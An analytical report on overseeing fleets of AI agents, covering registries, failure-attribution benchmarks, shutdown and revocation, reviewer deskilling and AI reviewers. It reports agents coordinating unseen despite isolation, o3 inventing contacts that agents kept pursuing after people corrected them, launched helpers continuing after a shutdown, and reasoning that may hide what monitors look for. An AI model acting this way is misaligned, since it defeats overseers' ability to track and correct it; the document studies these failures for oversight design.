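- an expiry date, after which the agent loses its access unless the owner renews it

The expiry date is probably the most valuable of these entries because it still works when nobody maintains the registry. If an agent's owner leaves the company and no one takes over, the registry will still show the old name, but the agent will stop because nobody renews it. Without an expiry date, the agent would keep its access until somebody remembered it.

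An automatic cutoff can also cause damage. An agent that processes payroll shouldn't stop on the last day of the month because its owner is on vacation. The system could warn the owner and a deputy well in advance, and have a person review the most important agents instead of cutting them off automatically.

Permissions need more checking than the other entries because companies tend to be too confident about them. In the EMA survey, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% limited each agent to the minimum access when setting it up.

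### Finding unregistered agents

A registry that relies on a form will miss agents whose creators didn't know about the form or didn't bother to fill it in. Companies can search for these agents with software that scans employees' computers and online accounts.

Columbus reports that in August 2026, a Fortune 500 company switched on a CrowdStrike feature that searches for agents and found 18,000 on its computers, of which it had approved 300. This is the closest thing to a measured effect of discovery, but it comes from one customer, and CrowdStrike used it to launch a product. CrowdStrike wouldn't say how many of the other 17,700 were agents that employees were using without permission. They included popular coding tools such as Claude Code and Cursor, so many may have been ordinary copies of a few products.

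If the hypothetical company had the same ratio, its 50 listed agents would be among 3,000 in total. If the unlisted agents were as busy as the listed ones, the reviewers' 300 careful reviews a day would cover 0.25% of consequential actions, not 15%. They probably wouldn't be, but a coverage figure that leaves out unknown agents can still be very misleading.

Finding agents doesn't ensure that anyone checks them. If a person spent 15 minutes each quarter reviewing each of the 18,000 entries, the reviews would take 4,500 hours a quarter, the full-time work of about nine people. A large company will have to group similar agents, such as all copies of a coding assistant with the same permissions, under one entry and individually review only those that can do serious damage.

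Software can also create registry entries. CrowdStrike demonstrated a system that found an engineer's coding agent and registered it without anyone's involvement. This keeps the registry complete, but no person has decided whether the agent should exist or what it should be allowed to do. A company that relied on automatic registration could end up with a full registry that nobody has read.

Gartner's Max Goss, whom Mousicos quotes, advises companies against trying to block every agent they haven't approved, because employees will find ways around the restrictions. That seems right for low-risk tools, since an agent on an employee's private account is even harder to find. His argument is weaker against blocking unregistered agents from the payment system, which the company controls and employees can't easily replace.

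### Fewer platforms

A company could also reduce the number of platforms. A single platform would give reviewers one log to search, one set of approval rules and one place to switch agents off. Some indirect evidence suggests this would help. The shared dashboard in the ParallelPilot experiment helped developers notice when an agent needed them, although they already had a single tool for running the agents. In the IBM survey, 63% of the high-performing organizations said tools that work together had helped them respond to attacks, which supports connecting tools but not necessarily having fewer of them.

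Consolidation makes a company dependent on one supplier, which it can't easily leave if the supplier raises its prices or offers poor logs. When Plumb's survey asked companies for their biggest concern in choosing a platform, 37% named limits on security and permissions, 23% being locked in to one vendor, and 22% limited visibility into what agents do. So companies sometimes use several platforms to get more control over their agents, even though this scatters the records.

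A single platform is also a single point of failure. Suppose each platform independently has a 2% chance of a serious security breach each year. A company with all its agents on one platform has a 2% chance that a breach exposes them all. If it spreads them evenly over three, the chance of at least one breach rises to 5.9%, but a breach usually exposes only a third of the agents, and the chance that all three platforms are breached in the same year is less than one in 100,000. The average share of agents exposed is 2% either way. Using several platforms therefore makes breaches more frequent but smaller, which is better for a company that could survive losing a third of its agents but not all of them.

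This advantage shrinks if the platforms aren't independent, for example because they all use the same login system. It also shrinks if the security team can't set up all three platforms properly, since each would then be more likely to fail.

For many companies, the best compromise is probably to keep a few platforms but require all of them to use the same registry and send their records to a shared log. Reviewers could then compare a refund on one platform with a credit on another without the company moving all its agents to one supplier. The shared log would also be a common point of failure, and if it broke, the agents could keep working while nobody could see what they were doing. Agents should have to pause their riskier actions whenever the log is unavailable.

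## Tracing, stopping and reversing what agents did

A shared log makes agents' records easier to find, but someone still has to use them to work out what went wrong, then stop it and repair the damage. All three tasks are harder when several agents contributed to the result.

### One wrong refund

Suppose a customer buys $400 of cookware and complains that a $40 lid arrived cracked. Four agents handle the complaint:

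- An intake agent summarizes the email as "item in order 5512 arrived damaged, customer wants refund".
- An order agent reports that order 5512 cost $400 and arrived nine days ago.
- A decision agent finds that the company refunds damaged goods within 30 days and writes "approve refund for order 5512".
- A payment agent sends the customer $400.

The decision agent may approve refunds of up to $100, and a person has to approve anything larger. But the software that enforces this rule checks the amount in the decision agent's message, and this message didn't include one. The payment agent has its own limit of $1,000, so the payment went through.

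An auditor has to answer five questions about this refund:

| Question | Answer | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked, and for what? | The customer, for $40 | The original email |
| Which agent decided? | The decision agent approved a refund, but the payment agent chose the amount | The message between them |
| On what evidence? | The order's total and delivery date, without the lid's price | Everything the decision agent received |
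| Under whose permission? | The payment agent's $1,000 limit | The permissions in force at the time |
| Where could a person have stepped in? | Between the decision and the payment | The approval rule and the record of its check |

All four logs could be complete and accurate without explaining the refund. The order did contain a damaged item, it did cost $400, and the payment was within the payment agent's limit. The mistake came from what the messages left out, and an auditor can see it only by comparing the email with the payment.

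It is also unclear which agent to blame. The intake agent could have mentioned the lid, the order agent could have listed the price of each item, the decision agent could have asked which item was damaged, and the payment agent could have refused a request without an amount. Any one of these would have prevented the error. Reid and colleagues distinguish cases like this, where the decisive step is hard to identify, from cases where no decisive step exists because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. When the refund and loyalty agents together overpaid a customer, neither took a decisive step, so better records wouldn't reveal one.

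### Finding the responsible agent and step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the benchmark that most later work uses. It contains 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts labeled each run with the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. By this definition, the intake agent caused the wrong refund.

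The experts spent 84 hours labeling the failures, or about 27 minutes on each. At that rate, tracing all 20 errors that the hypothetical company's 50 agents make in a day would take about nine hours, more than a full day's work for one of its five reviewers. Automated tools were a poor substitute in 2025, when the highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the right agent and 14.2% for identifying the right step.

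Tools have improved a lot since then. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DuoTrace, a filter that learns what successful runs look like. It picks out the most unusual 20% of steps in a failed run and passes them, with the steps directly connected to them, to a language model. *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network on a language model's internal activity while the language model processes a run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failed runs that includes everything each agent received as well as what it wrote.

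| Benchmark | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Who&When | Best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | ReCast | – | 41.6% |
| Who&When | DuoTrace with CORRECT, an existing tool | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| TraceElephant | An agent that searches the full logs | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant | The same, with reruns to test its guesses | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Who&When Pro | ReCast | – | 91.4% |

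Even with DuoTrace, an auditor would be looking at the wrong step half of the time. DuoTrace also did much worse on long runs. With it, CORRECT found the right step in 58.7% of the generally shorter runs in Who&When and 31.0% of the longer, more complex ones. In the TraceElephant tests shown in the table, the tool also received the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, the agent that searched the logs named the right step only 26.1% of the time.

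ReCast's 91.4% is weak evidence of how well it would explain a real company's failures, because Who&When Pro consists of runs in which researchers deliberately planted an error. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found that planting can leave clues. In two of the benchmark's systems, a simple word-based classifier found 95–100% of the errors using only the wording of each step's reasoning, without checking it against the rest of the run. On a different benchmark, a similar classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors but only 20.0% of those that arose naturally. Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast, so some of its score may reflect real skill.

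A tool can also identify the faulty step from its position alone. In ReCast's tests, always blaming the first step was right in 16% of the shorter Who&When runs. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends reporting how much a tool outperforms the best rule based only on position.

### Disagreement about the cause

Other evidence suggests that the scores understate how useful these tools are, because the labels are debatable. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) had three experts independently label 289 runs. In up to about 60% of cases, the experts disagreed about which step caused the failure, often because they had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task. A tool that gives a reasonable answer can therefore still be marked wrong.

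TraceElephant defines the decisive step differently from Who&When. If a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch a mistake and misses it, TraceElephant attributes the failure to that agent. If the decision agent's job included checking the amount, TraceElephant would attribute the wrong refund to the decision agent, whereas Who&When would attribute it to the intake agent. Both answers are defensible, but the first leads the company to fix the check and the second leads it to fix the summaries.

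Experts can also mislabel the cause of a failure. In 37 of 88 runs from Who&When, Wang and colleagues traced the error to an earlier step than the experts had marked. In the 25 runs where a content filter blocked the orchestrator and the surrounding software printed its own answer, the experts blamed a different agent 21 times. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports a similar problem in 40 runs labeled by one person and one AI model. The person and the model each placed most of their labels at steps where the agent's chance of success had already fallen or where it didn't change.

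*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a finished record can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. It proposes that investigators restore the system to an earlier point, change one thing and let the agent continue. In the refund case, an auditor could disconnect a copy of the system from the bank, add the lid's price to the order agent's report and see whether the payment changes. The auditor would need to repeat this several times with and without the change, because agents don't always respond the same way.

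Restoring an earlier state exactly is difficult. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. When the tools failed 20% of the time, runs from restored copies differed from the original run in 20 of 24 cases, even though the saved states were identical. The copies had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers, and once the researchers saved that too, all 24 runs matched. The test involved no AI model, so restoring a real agent exactly is probably harder. The details of the change also matter. In an example from *ReplayRCA* (2026), nearly identical diagnoses led to very different success rates after repair.

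### Why an agent's reasoning isn't enough

An auditor can't safely skip all this by reading what the decision agent wrote before it approved the refund, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the strategy it acts on. The agent might write that it approved the refund because the item was damaged, even though it would have refused if the customer hadn't threatened to post a bad review.

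Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which researchers gave models the same wrong claim, word for word, labeled either as part of the model's own earlier thinking or as something from a user, a tool or stored memory. Changing the label raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. A person reading one of these transcripts would see the claim and the model's response, but would have little reason to suspect that the label had mattered so much.

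Reid and colleagues still consider written reasoning one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions, partly because models can't solve some tasks without writing out certain steps. They also warn that this reasoning may become less readable as developers train models for efficiency, and that training agents against a monitor's scores could teach them to hide what the monitor looks for. Auditors should probably treat the reasoning as evidence that needs checking. If the decision agent's reasoning doesn't mention the threat, the auditor can remove the threat from the email and rerun the case to see whether the decision changes.

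### Records an auditor can use

The best evidence about what to record comes from TraceElephant. When Chen and colleagues hid each agent's inputs but left its outputs visible, the log-searching agent's share of correctly identified steps fell from 30% to 19%. They also estimate that developers couldn't reliably explain at least 21% of the failures in Who&When from outputs alone. A company that saves only its agents' messages and final answers therefore discards much of what an auditor needs.

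Most other remedies come from Reid and colleagues, who recommend but do not test them. One is to give every running agent its own identity, linked to its owner. If 20 copies of the payment agent share one login, the bank's records show that "payments" sent $400 but not which copy sent it or for whom. An agent that works for several people also needs to record whose request it is handling each time.

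Knowing which agent acted doesn't settle who is legally responsible. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, point out that current technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to act, but not whether somebody validly granted that permission or who is liable for the result. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a "many hands" problem under the EU's AI Act, where responsibility is divided among the model's developer, the company that built the agent and the company that uses it. Companies are unlikely to avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

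A readable handoff record would help when every log looks fine. Each time one agent passes work to another, the record lists the sender, receiver, goal, task and relevant facts in fixed fields. In the refund case, an auditor would immediately notice an empty amount field. Reid and colleagues also suggest recording what the receiving agent inferred, such as "no amount given, so I used the order total". That entry would have exposed the mistake directly, although it has the same weakness as any other written reasoning.

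Agents also shouldn't be able to change the log. The agent that renamed its account to "Alex Turner" shows how easily an agent could make records misleading without trying to hide anything. The safest arrangement is to have separate software write the log and give no agent permission to edit it. This is practical, since Chen and colleagues captured complete records by intercepting the traffic between agents and their models, without modifying the agents. A company can also give each entry a digital fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Altering an old entry would then break every later fingerprint, unless the agent could recalculate them all. These measures protect entries from later changes but don't ensure that the entries were true when written.

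### Detecting the error and stopping the agents

After an agent makes a mistake, the company needs to detect it, stop the agents involved, revoke their permissions, undo what it can and repair the rest. Detection is difficult because an agent can fail silently, and the effects of an early bad decision may appear only many steps later, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) explains. The wrong refund wouldn't cause a crash, and a customer who received $360 too much might not complain. With four agents, the person who notices the missing money may not be the one who knows how the intake agent works.

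Large groups of agents can be even harder to monitor. The evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that hundreds of OpenAI's agents had coordinated in July, although they were supposed to be isolated. This shows that many agents can work together without their overseers noticing.

Problems can also go uncorrected after they are noticed. In 29 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, something flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the problem returned in another form. Because all of these runs failed, they can't show how often correction works in general.

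Stopping an agent is simple only if it works alone. Suppose a manager discovers the refund problem at 6 p.m. and shuts down the decision agent, which has launched 20 helper agents that each approve six refunds an hour. If the helpers keep running unnoticed until 8 a.m., they will approve another 1,680 refunds.

Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an agent automatically shut down every agent it launched. In their version, the agent being shut down sends the signal to the others, which wouldn't work if it had crashed. It would be safer for separate software to keep a list of which agent launched which and to shut down the launched agents itself.

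Time limits are a useful backup because they work even if no one finds the helpers. With a limit of 30 minutes, the 20 helpers could approve at most 60 more refunds. But if helpers can launch new helpers with a fresh 30 minutes each, the work could continue indefinitely. A helper should therefore get only the time its parent has left. Reid and colleagues also suggest capping the number of helpers that can run at once. Agents that change important records also need a way to stop safely when their time runs out.

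### Revoking permissions

A stopped agent may still have a valid login that another copy of it can use. If the payment agent shares an account with the payroll system, revoking that account would also stop wages, so a manager might reasonably hesitate to revoke it while the refunds continue. If each agent had its own account, the manager could revoke one without affecting the others.

Some systems check an agent's permissions only when a task begins, so an agent partway through a long task could keep using a permission after someone has revoked it. Reid and colleagues recommend checking again before every action that needs special permission, especially after a delay or a handoff.

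Narrowing permissions at each delegation can prevent some errors from happening at all. The payment agent sent $400 because the system considered only its own limit. If a request instead carried the limits of every agent it had passed through, the lowest would apply:

limit for this request = min($100, $1,000) = $100

The payment would have failed and a person would have had to look at it. Security researchers call the original problem a "confused deputy": an agent that lacks permission to do something gets it done by asking an agent that has permission. Language models are particularly prone to this because developers generally don't train them to question whether a request is authorized.

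Narrow permissions have a drawback, since every blocked request either fails or waits for somebody to handle it. They also don't prevent mistakes within the limit. If the order had cost $90, the customer would have received $50 too much, and no permission check would have prevented it.

### Undoing and repairing the damage

Restoring the payment agent wouldn't get the money back. Once a payment or a customer's data has reached another organization, the company needs that organization's cooperation, or possibly a court, to recover it.

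Restoring an agent from a checkpoint can make things worse. Wang and colleagues cite research showing that restored agents can repeat actions they have already completed, including payments. Ordinary software avoids paying twice by using the same reference number each time it retries a payment. But an agent writes its request anew each time, so a reference number derived from the wording may not match, and a restored payment agent could send a second $400. A safer system would keep a separate list of completed payments, identified by order and complaint, and check it before paying.

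The more reliable solution is to delay actions that are hard to reverse. If the company held refunds for a day, anyone who noticed the error in that time could cancel the payment. This works only if the company usually detects errors within a day, and it makes honest customers wait. Holding only refunds above $100 would avoid most of the waiting.

Experiments provide little evidence about undoing real effects. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents didn't touch any shared or outside system. Their finding that restoring the agent would have been enough in 35 runs is therefore probably optimistic for agents that send payments or emails.

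Repairing an error means dealing with everything it has already affected. The company would have to correct its accounts, decide whether to ask the customer to return $360, and search for other refunds with the same flaw. It would also have to check whether the agents had saved "refund the whole order when an item is damaged" in their memory as a precedent, and delete it if they had.

Reid and colleagues describe an incident that shows how hard such errors can be to correct. In 2025, four AI agents in a public experiment called AI Village were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name, which the agents then treated as proof that the list existed. They searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Deleting o3's original message wouldn't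 have helped, because the false belief had spread to the shared files and the agents' memories. Labels showing who created each file, and from what source, would at least have let someone find and remove everything that depended on the invented list.

### Testing whether reviewers can reconstruct a case

A company can check whether its records are good enough before it needs them. Reid and colleagues suggest picking finished cases at random and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have intervened. The company then measures how accurate the reviewers are, how long they take, how many handoffs they miss and how confident they feel. Confidence is worth recording because people can be badly wrong about their own reviews, like the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* who missed hidden defects.

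Even experts often disagree about real failures, so some of the test cases should contain a planted error whose cause the company already knows. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, as they were for Xu and Gao's classifier, so a good result on planted errors alone would prove little. The company could also give reviewers similar cases that passed through two, four and eight agents. If reviewers can explain most of the two-agent cases but few of the eight-agent ones, adding agents has made the company's work harder to audit, even if its logs are complete.

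## How overseers lose skill and organizations lose overseers

Reviewers who can reconstruct a case today may be unable to in five years. Many of them learned the work by doing it, but agents now do most of it, so their replacements may never learn it.

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then to watch the system and take over when it fails.

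Skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new target level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. After years of only watching, an experienced operator may perform like a novice again. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when people rarely use it, and classroom teaching without practice is a poor substitute for using it.

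The operator also knows less about the current state of the process. People who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator taking over in an emergency has no time to do that. Takeovers happen when something unusual has gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than average but has less.

A claims handler who used to read every insurance claim and now sees only those that confuse the agent gets less practice, and better agents leave even fewer cases to practice on. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. She also reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations of operators wouldn't have.

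This slow loss of skill is different from tiredness. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. A break helps with that, and presumably with approval fatigue, but it doesn't restore a reviewer's forgotten ability to assess claims. A company could distinguish the two problems by testing reviewers on unaided work at the start of the day, before they get tired.

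### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors with an average of 28 years of experience at four Polish centers that introduced an AI system for spotting growths in late 2021. The centers then switched the AI on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

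*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 examinations. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
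|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group got significantly worse after the AI was gone. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing may explain why their results differed from those of the Polish doctors. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, so they may have lost some concentration or motivation that returns once doctors stop using AI entirely.

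The Polish result may also have little to do with AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. The patients differed too, and adjusting for age and sex may not have removed every difference. The 25.3% in the table could mean that doctors lost skill and the AI only partly made up for it, or that the heavier workload lowered detection with and without AI.

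But the Norwegian study does not prove that skills are safe. Its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish fall. These doctors also found no more growths with the AI than without it, so they may not have relied on it enough to lose skill. Some of the inexperienced doctors did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and they were still learning throughout, which could hide a loss of skill.

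*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' diagnoses, concludes that the evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting such losses are. That seems right, but even a temporary loss would matter for companies with agents. Their reviewers are more like the Polish doctors than the Norwegian ones, and they would keep working with agents, so the effect would have no chance to wear off.

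### Programmers and office workers

Nobody seems to have published a comparable before-and-after measurement of experienced programmers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that randomized experiments are mostly small and mostly test people who are still acquiring a skill rather than people who already have it.

The most relevant study is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), in which 52 mostly junior engineers learned Trio, a Python library none of them knew, with or without an AI assistant. Anthropic reports that the AI group scored 50% on a quiz afterwards and the others scored 67%. The gap was largest on debugging questions, which most resemble a reviewer's work. The AI group saved about two minutes out of 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

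The AI group scored 17 percentage points lower, which is about 25% lower, not 17% as InfoQ (2026) states. InfoQ also reports that engineers who asked the AI conceptual questions scored at least 65%, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. The engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked conceptual questions may have been stronger to begin with.

These engineers failed to learn something new, and the experiment can't show whether they lost anything they already knew. But experienced reviewers also have to learn, for example when an agent writes in a language that is new to them. The developer who released a feature in Go had been using the language for only a few weeks.

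*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in ordinary people. In the largest experiment, participants worked on 11 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then three more without it. Those who had used the AI solved 71% of the last three, and the others solved 77%. An earlier version found a bigger gap, 57% versus 74%, but its rules for excluding participants probably made the AI group look worse.

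In the largest experiment, people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the people in each group. The session took about 15 minutes, so the results show what happens when people briefly skip practice and then lose the AI without warning. We can infer very little from them about a skilled accountant who has worked with agents for two years.

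Surveys give a more positive picture. Choudhuri and Houck (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked 331 Microsoft developers what AI lets them do that they couldn't do before, and 36.9% described work they previously couldn't do. But the question invited positive answers, and producing something with AI is easier than judging whether it is right. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) followed professional engineers over time, but it also relied on their own perceptions. This is a serious weakness if people can't notice their own decline, a risk that *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) draws from earlier research on automation.

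### Does overseeing AI make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that adding more AI agents to an organization erodes human oversight. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers train agents on data that includes careless approvals, which makes the agents harder to oversee. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

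| Link | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Using AI weakens people's own skills | Measured in a few studies, with mixed results |
| Less skilled overseers approve more bad work | Plausible, but not measured over time |
| Developers treat approvals as a sign of success | Common in training and evaluation, though its extent for agents is unclear |
| Agents learn to produce confident, easily skimmed summaries | Conjecture, supported by findings that people prefer and trust flattering models |
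| These summaries weaken scrutiny further | Conjecture |

Even the evidence that overseers lose skill is weaker than it looks, because most of the studies are about people who used AI to help with a task. Overseeing an agent is a different activity and provides some practice. A developer who reads agents' code every day may get worse at writing code but better at reading it. How much this practice protects oversight depends on whether people can find subtle errors in work they no longer do themselves, which the studies don't show.

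The loop also depends on overseers still paying some attention. A reviewer who approves everything approves confident summaries no more often than hesitant ones, so training doesn't favor confidence. The danger is greatest with reviewers who skim, since a well-written summary can sway them. Developers also increasingly use feedback from AI models instead of people. Mitchell and colleagues see this as another reason not to count on human feedback to correct agents, but it would also make careless human approvals matter less.

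An obvious objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues give three replies:

- A search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions and expects the user to authorize them as they happen.
- People already report trouble staying attentive, and early brain-activity measurements of people writing essays with AI point the same way.
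- Agents are improving faster than people can adjust, and better reasoning has made some errors more common, such as inventing tools that don't exist.

The first reply is the strongest. The second shows that people have difficulty now, as one would expect before they adapt. The third is partly right, but improving agents also make fewer mistakes on many tasks, so oversight may not get harder overall. The Norwegian results are some evidence for the objection, since the doctors did about as well as before once they worked alone again. But people can adapt only if they find out when they were wrong, and a reviewer who approves a subtly bad forecast may never find out.

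### Fewer managers and fewer juniors

An organization can also lose oversight capacity by employing fewer people who could provide it. According to Gallup, the average US manager had 12.1 direct reports in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 and nearly 50% more than in 2013. Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *The megamanager era* that the number has "nearly doubled" since 2013, which doesn't match Gallup's figure.

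The average is also misleading, because most managers have small teams and a minority have very large ones. Allwork.Space's *Managers Are Being Stretched Thin as Average Team Size Jumps* (2026) reports that the median team still has only five or six people, and that the recent increase in the average came mainly from teams of 25 or more. HR Brew's *Middle managers are feeling the pressure of flattened corporate structures* (2026) reports that 13% of managers have teams that large, while 66% manage fewer than ten people.

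Lichtenberg calls AI "both the cause and justification" of the change. His examples include a Meta division with 50 employees per manager and a 2024 Gartner forecast that one in five businesses would use AI to remove layers of management. These examples show that some companies have AI in mind when they cut managers, but not how much of the national increase AI explains. Gallup's figures imply an average of about eight direct reports in 2013, so roughly 70% of the increase had happened by 2024, before most companies used agents. Amazon has given lower costs as a reason for having fewer managers, a reason that would apply even without AI. A fairer test would compare companies that adopted agents with similar ones that didn't, both before and after the adoption.

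Managers who supervise more people have less time for each. Lichtenberg argues that the first thing to suffer is the coaching of junior staff, who will later become reviewers.

There may also be fewer overseers. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites Stanford research finding that employment of software developers aged 22–25 fell by nearly 20% from late 2022. AI probably contributed, but the decline began before coding agents were in use and while technology companies were cutting back after the pandemic. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, warns that organizations that stop hiring juniors now will have no senior developers in five to ten years. The warning is exaggerated for a single company, which can hire experienced people from its competitors, but companies can't all do this at once.

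The harm would take years to appear. Suppose the hypothetical company's five reviewers each stay for ten years, so one leaves every two years, and a junior needs six years to become a reviewer. If the company stops hiring juniors today, those already in training can replace everyone who leaves for the next six years. After ten years, though, it has three reviewers, and coverage of its original 50 agents has fallen from 15% to 9%. If it then starts hiring juniors again, they will need six years to become reviewers.

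### Ways to keep people skilled

Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend regular work without AI. At the hypothetical company, half an hour of practice a day per reviewer would take up about 6% of reviewing time and lower coverage from 15% to 14%. The company could give reviewers old cases, including rare failures, and compare their decisions with what turned out to be right.

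It is unclear how much unaided work people need to keep their skills. After AI was introduced, the Polish doctors still did 47% of their examinations without it, but their detection rate fell. If AI caused the drop, half an hour of unaided work a day may not be enough. But the study didn't include doctors who used AI for every examination, and they might have done worse.

Rotation, in which people move between tasks or between aided and unaided versions of the same task, is also untested as a way to preserve skill in overseeing agents. A reviewer who has just switched doesn't yet know what the agents have been doing, the same problem that led Bainbridge's operators to arrive early. Rotating every few weeks would probably cause this problem less often than rotating every few hours.

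A company can also reserve some decisions for people to make from start to finish. These should include some routine cases as well as hard ones, because Bainbridge warned that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. For example, someone who never handles ordinary refunds has little sense of what a strange one looks like.

Some experimental evidence suggests that AI tools designed to teach do less damage to users' skills. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Bastani and colleagues in which practicing math with GPT-4 hurt high school students' later performance without it, but a version designed as a tutor did less harm. *Agents That Teach* (2026) proposes coding agents that help developers learn while they work. It is uncertain whether this would help professionals under deadline pressure, since they could ignore the lesson and take the code.

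Finally, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers not benefit from the output they approve and that companies reward careful checking instead of volume. The reasoning is sound, since a developer whose bonus depends on finished features has a reason to check them less carefully, but no experiment they describe tests this with agents. Keeping reviewers from benefiting is difficult when they are also the users, as with most agents today. Rewarding reviewers for every rejection would create the opposite problem, since they could earn more by blocking good work. A company could instead judge reviewers on whether their approvals and rejections were right, using a sample of cases that someone else checks later.

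## Whether AI reviewers can supply the missing oversight

A company short of skilled reviewers could wait years for new ones, or it could have AI agents check each other's work. If these checks work, adding agents can increase oversight rather than erode it.

The main argument for AI reviewers is that they can read everything the agents produce. The hypothetical company's five human reviewers can check so little of the work that they catch only about 2.4 of the 20 errors its 50 agents make each day. Even if an AI reviewer caught only a third of the errors, it would find 6.7, nearly three times as many. It would also read the last trace of the day as closely as the first, and it could summarize the traces and rank the problems so that people start with the worst.

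The main drawback is false alarms. If the AI reviewer also flagged 5% of the 1,980 harmless actions, people would have about 106 flags a day to check and could easily review them all. If it flagged 20%, they would have about 400, which is more than they can review.

### What the person at the end doesn't see

In this arrangement, a worker agent acts and leaves a trace, an AI reviewer reads the trace, and a person reads the reviewer's verdict or summary. Information can be lost at each step.

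The trace may be wrong or incomplete. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent. One participant asked it to order a pizza with two side dishes. The agent's log recorded all three items going into the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two. When participants asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, the agent often failed because it never scrolled down to the appetizer section. A trace lists the pages an agent read, so it gives little sign of what the agent missed.

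An AI reviewer that reads only the trace inherits these gaps. If it read only the decision agent's messages about the cracked lid, for example, it could not notice the $360 mistake.

The person at the end of the review process then sees even less. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a concise summary can hide the decisive step, and that the system that acted may also write the explanation and validation that justify its action.

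Better summaries have limited benefits. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface that stated the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it on another 12 people. These participants found errors faster but were hardly more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. In an earlier round, people who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The extra confidence is worrying, though the groups were too small to rule out a modest gain in accuracy.

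### Testing AI supervisors by replay

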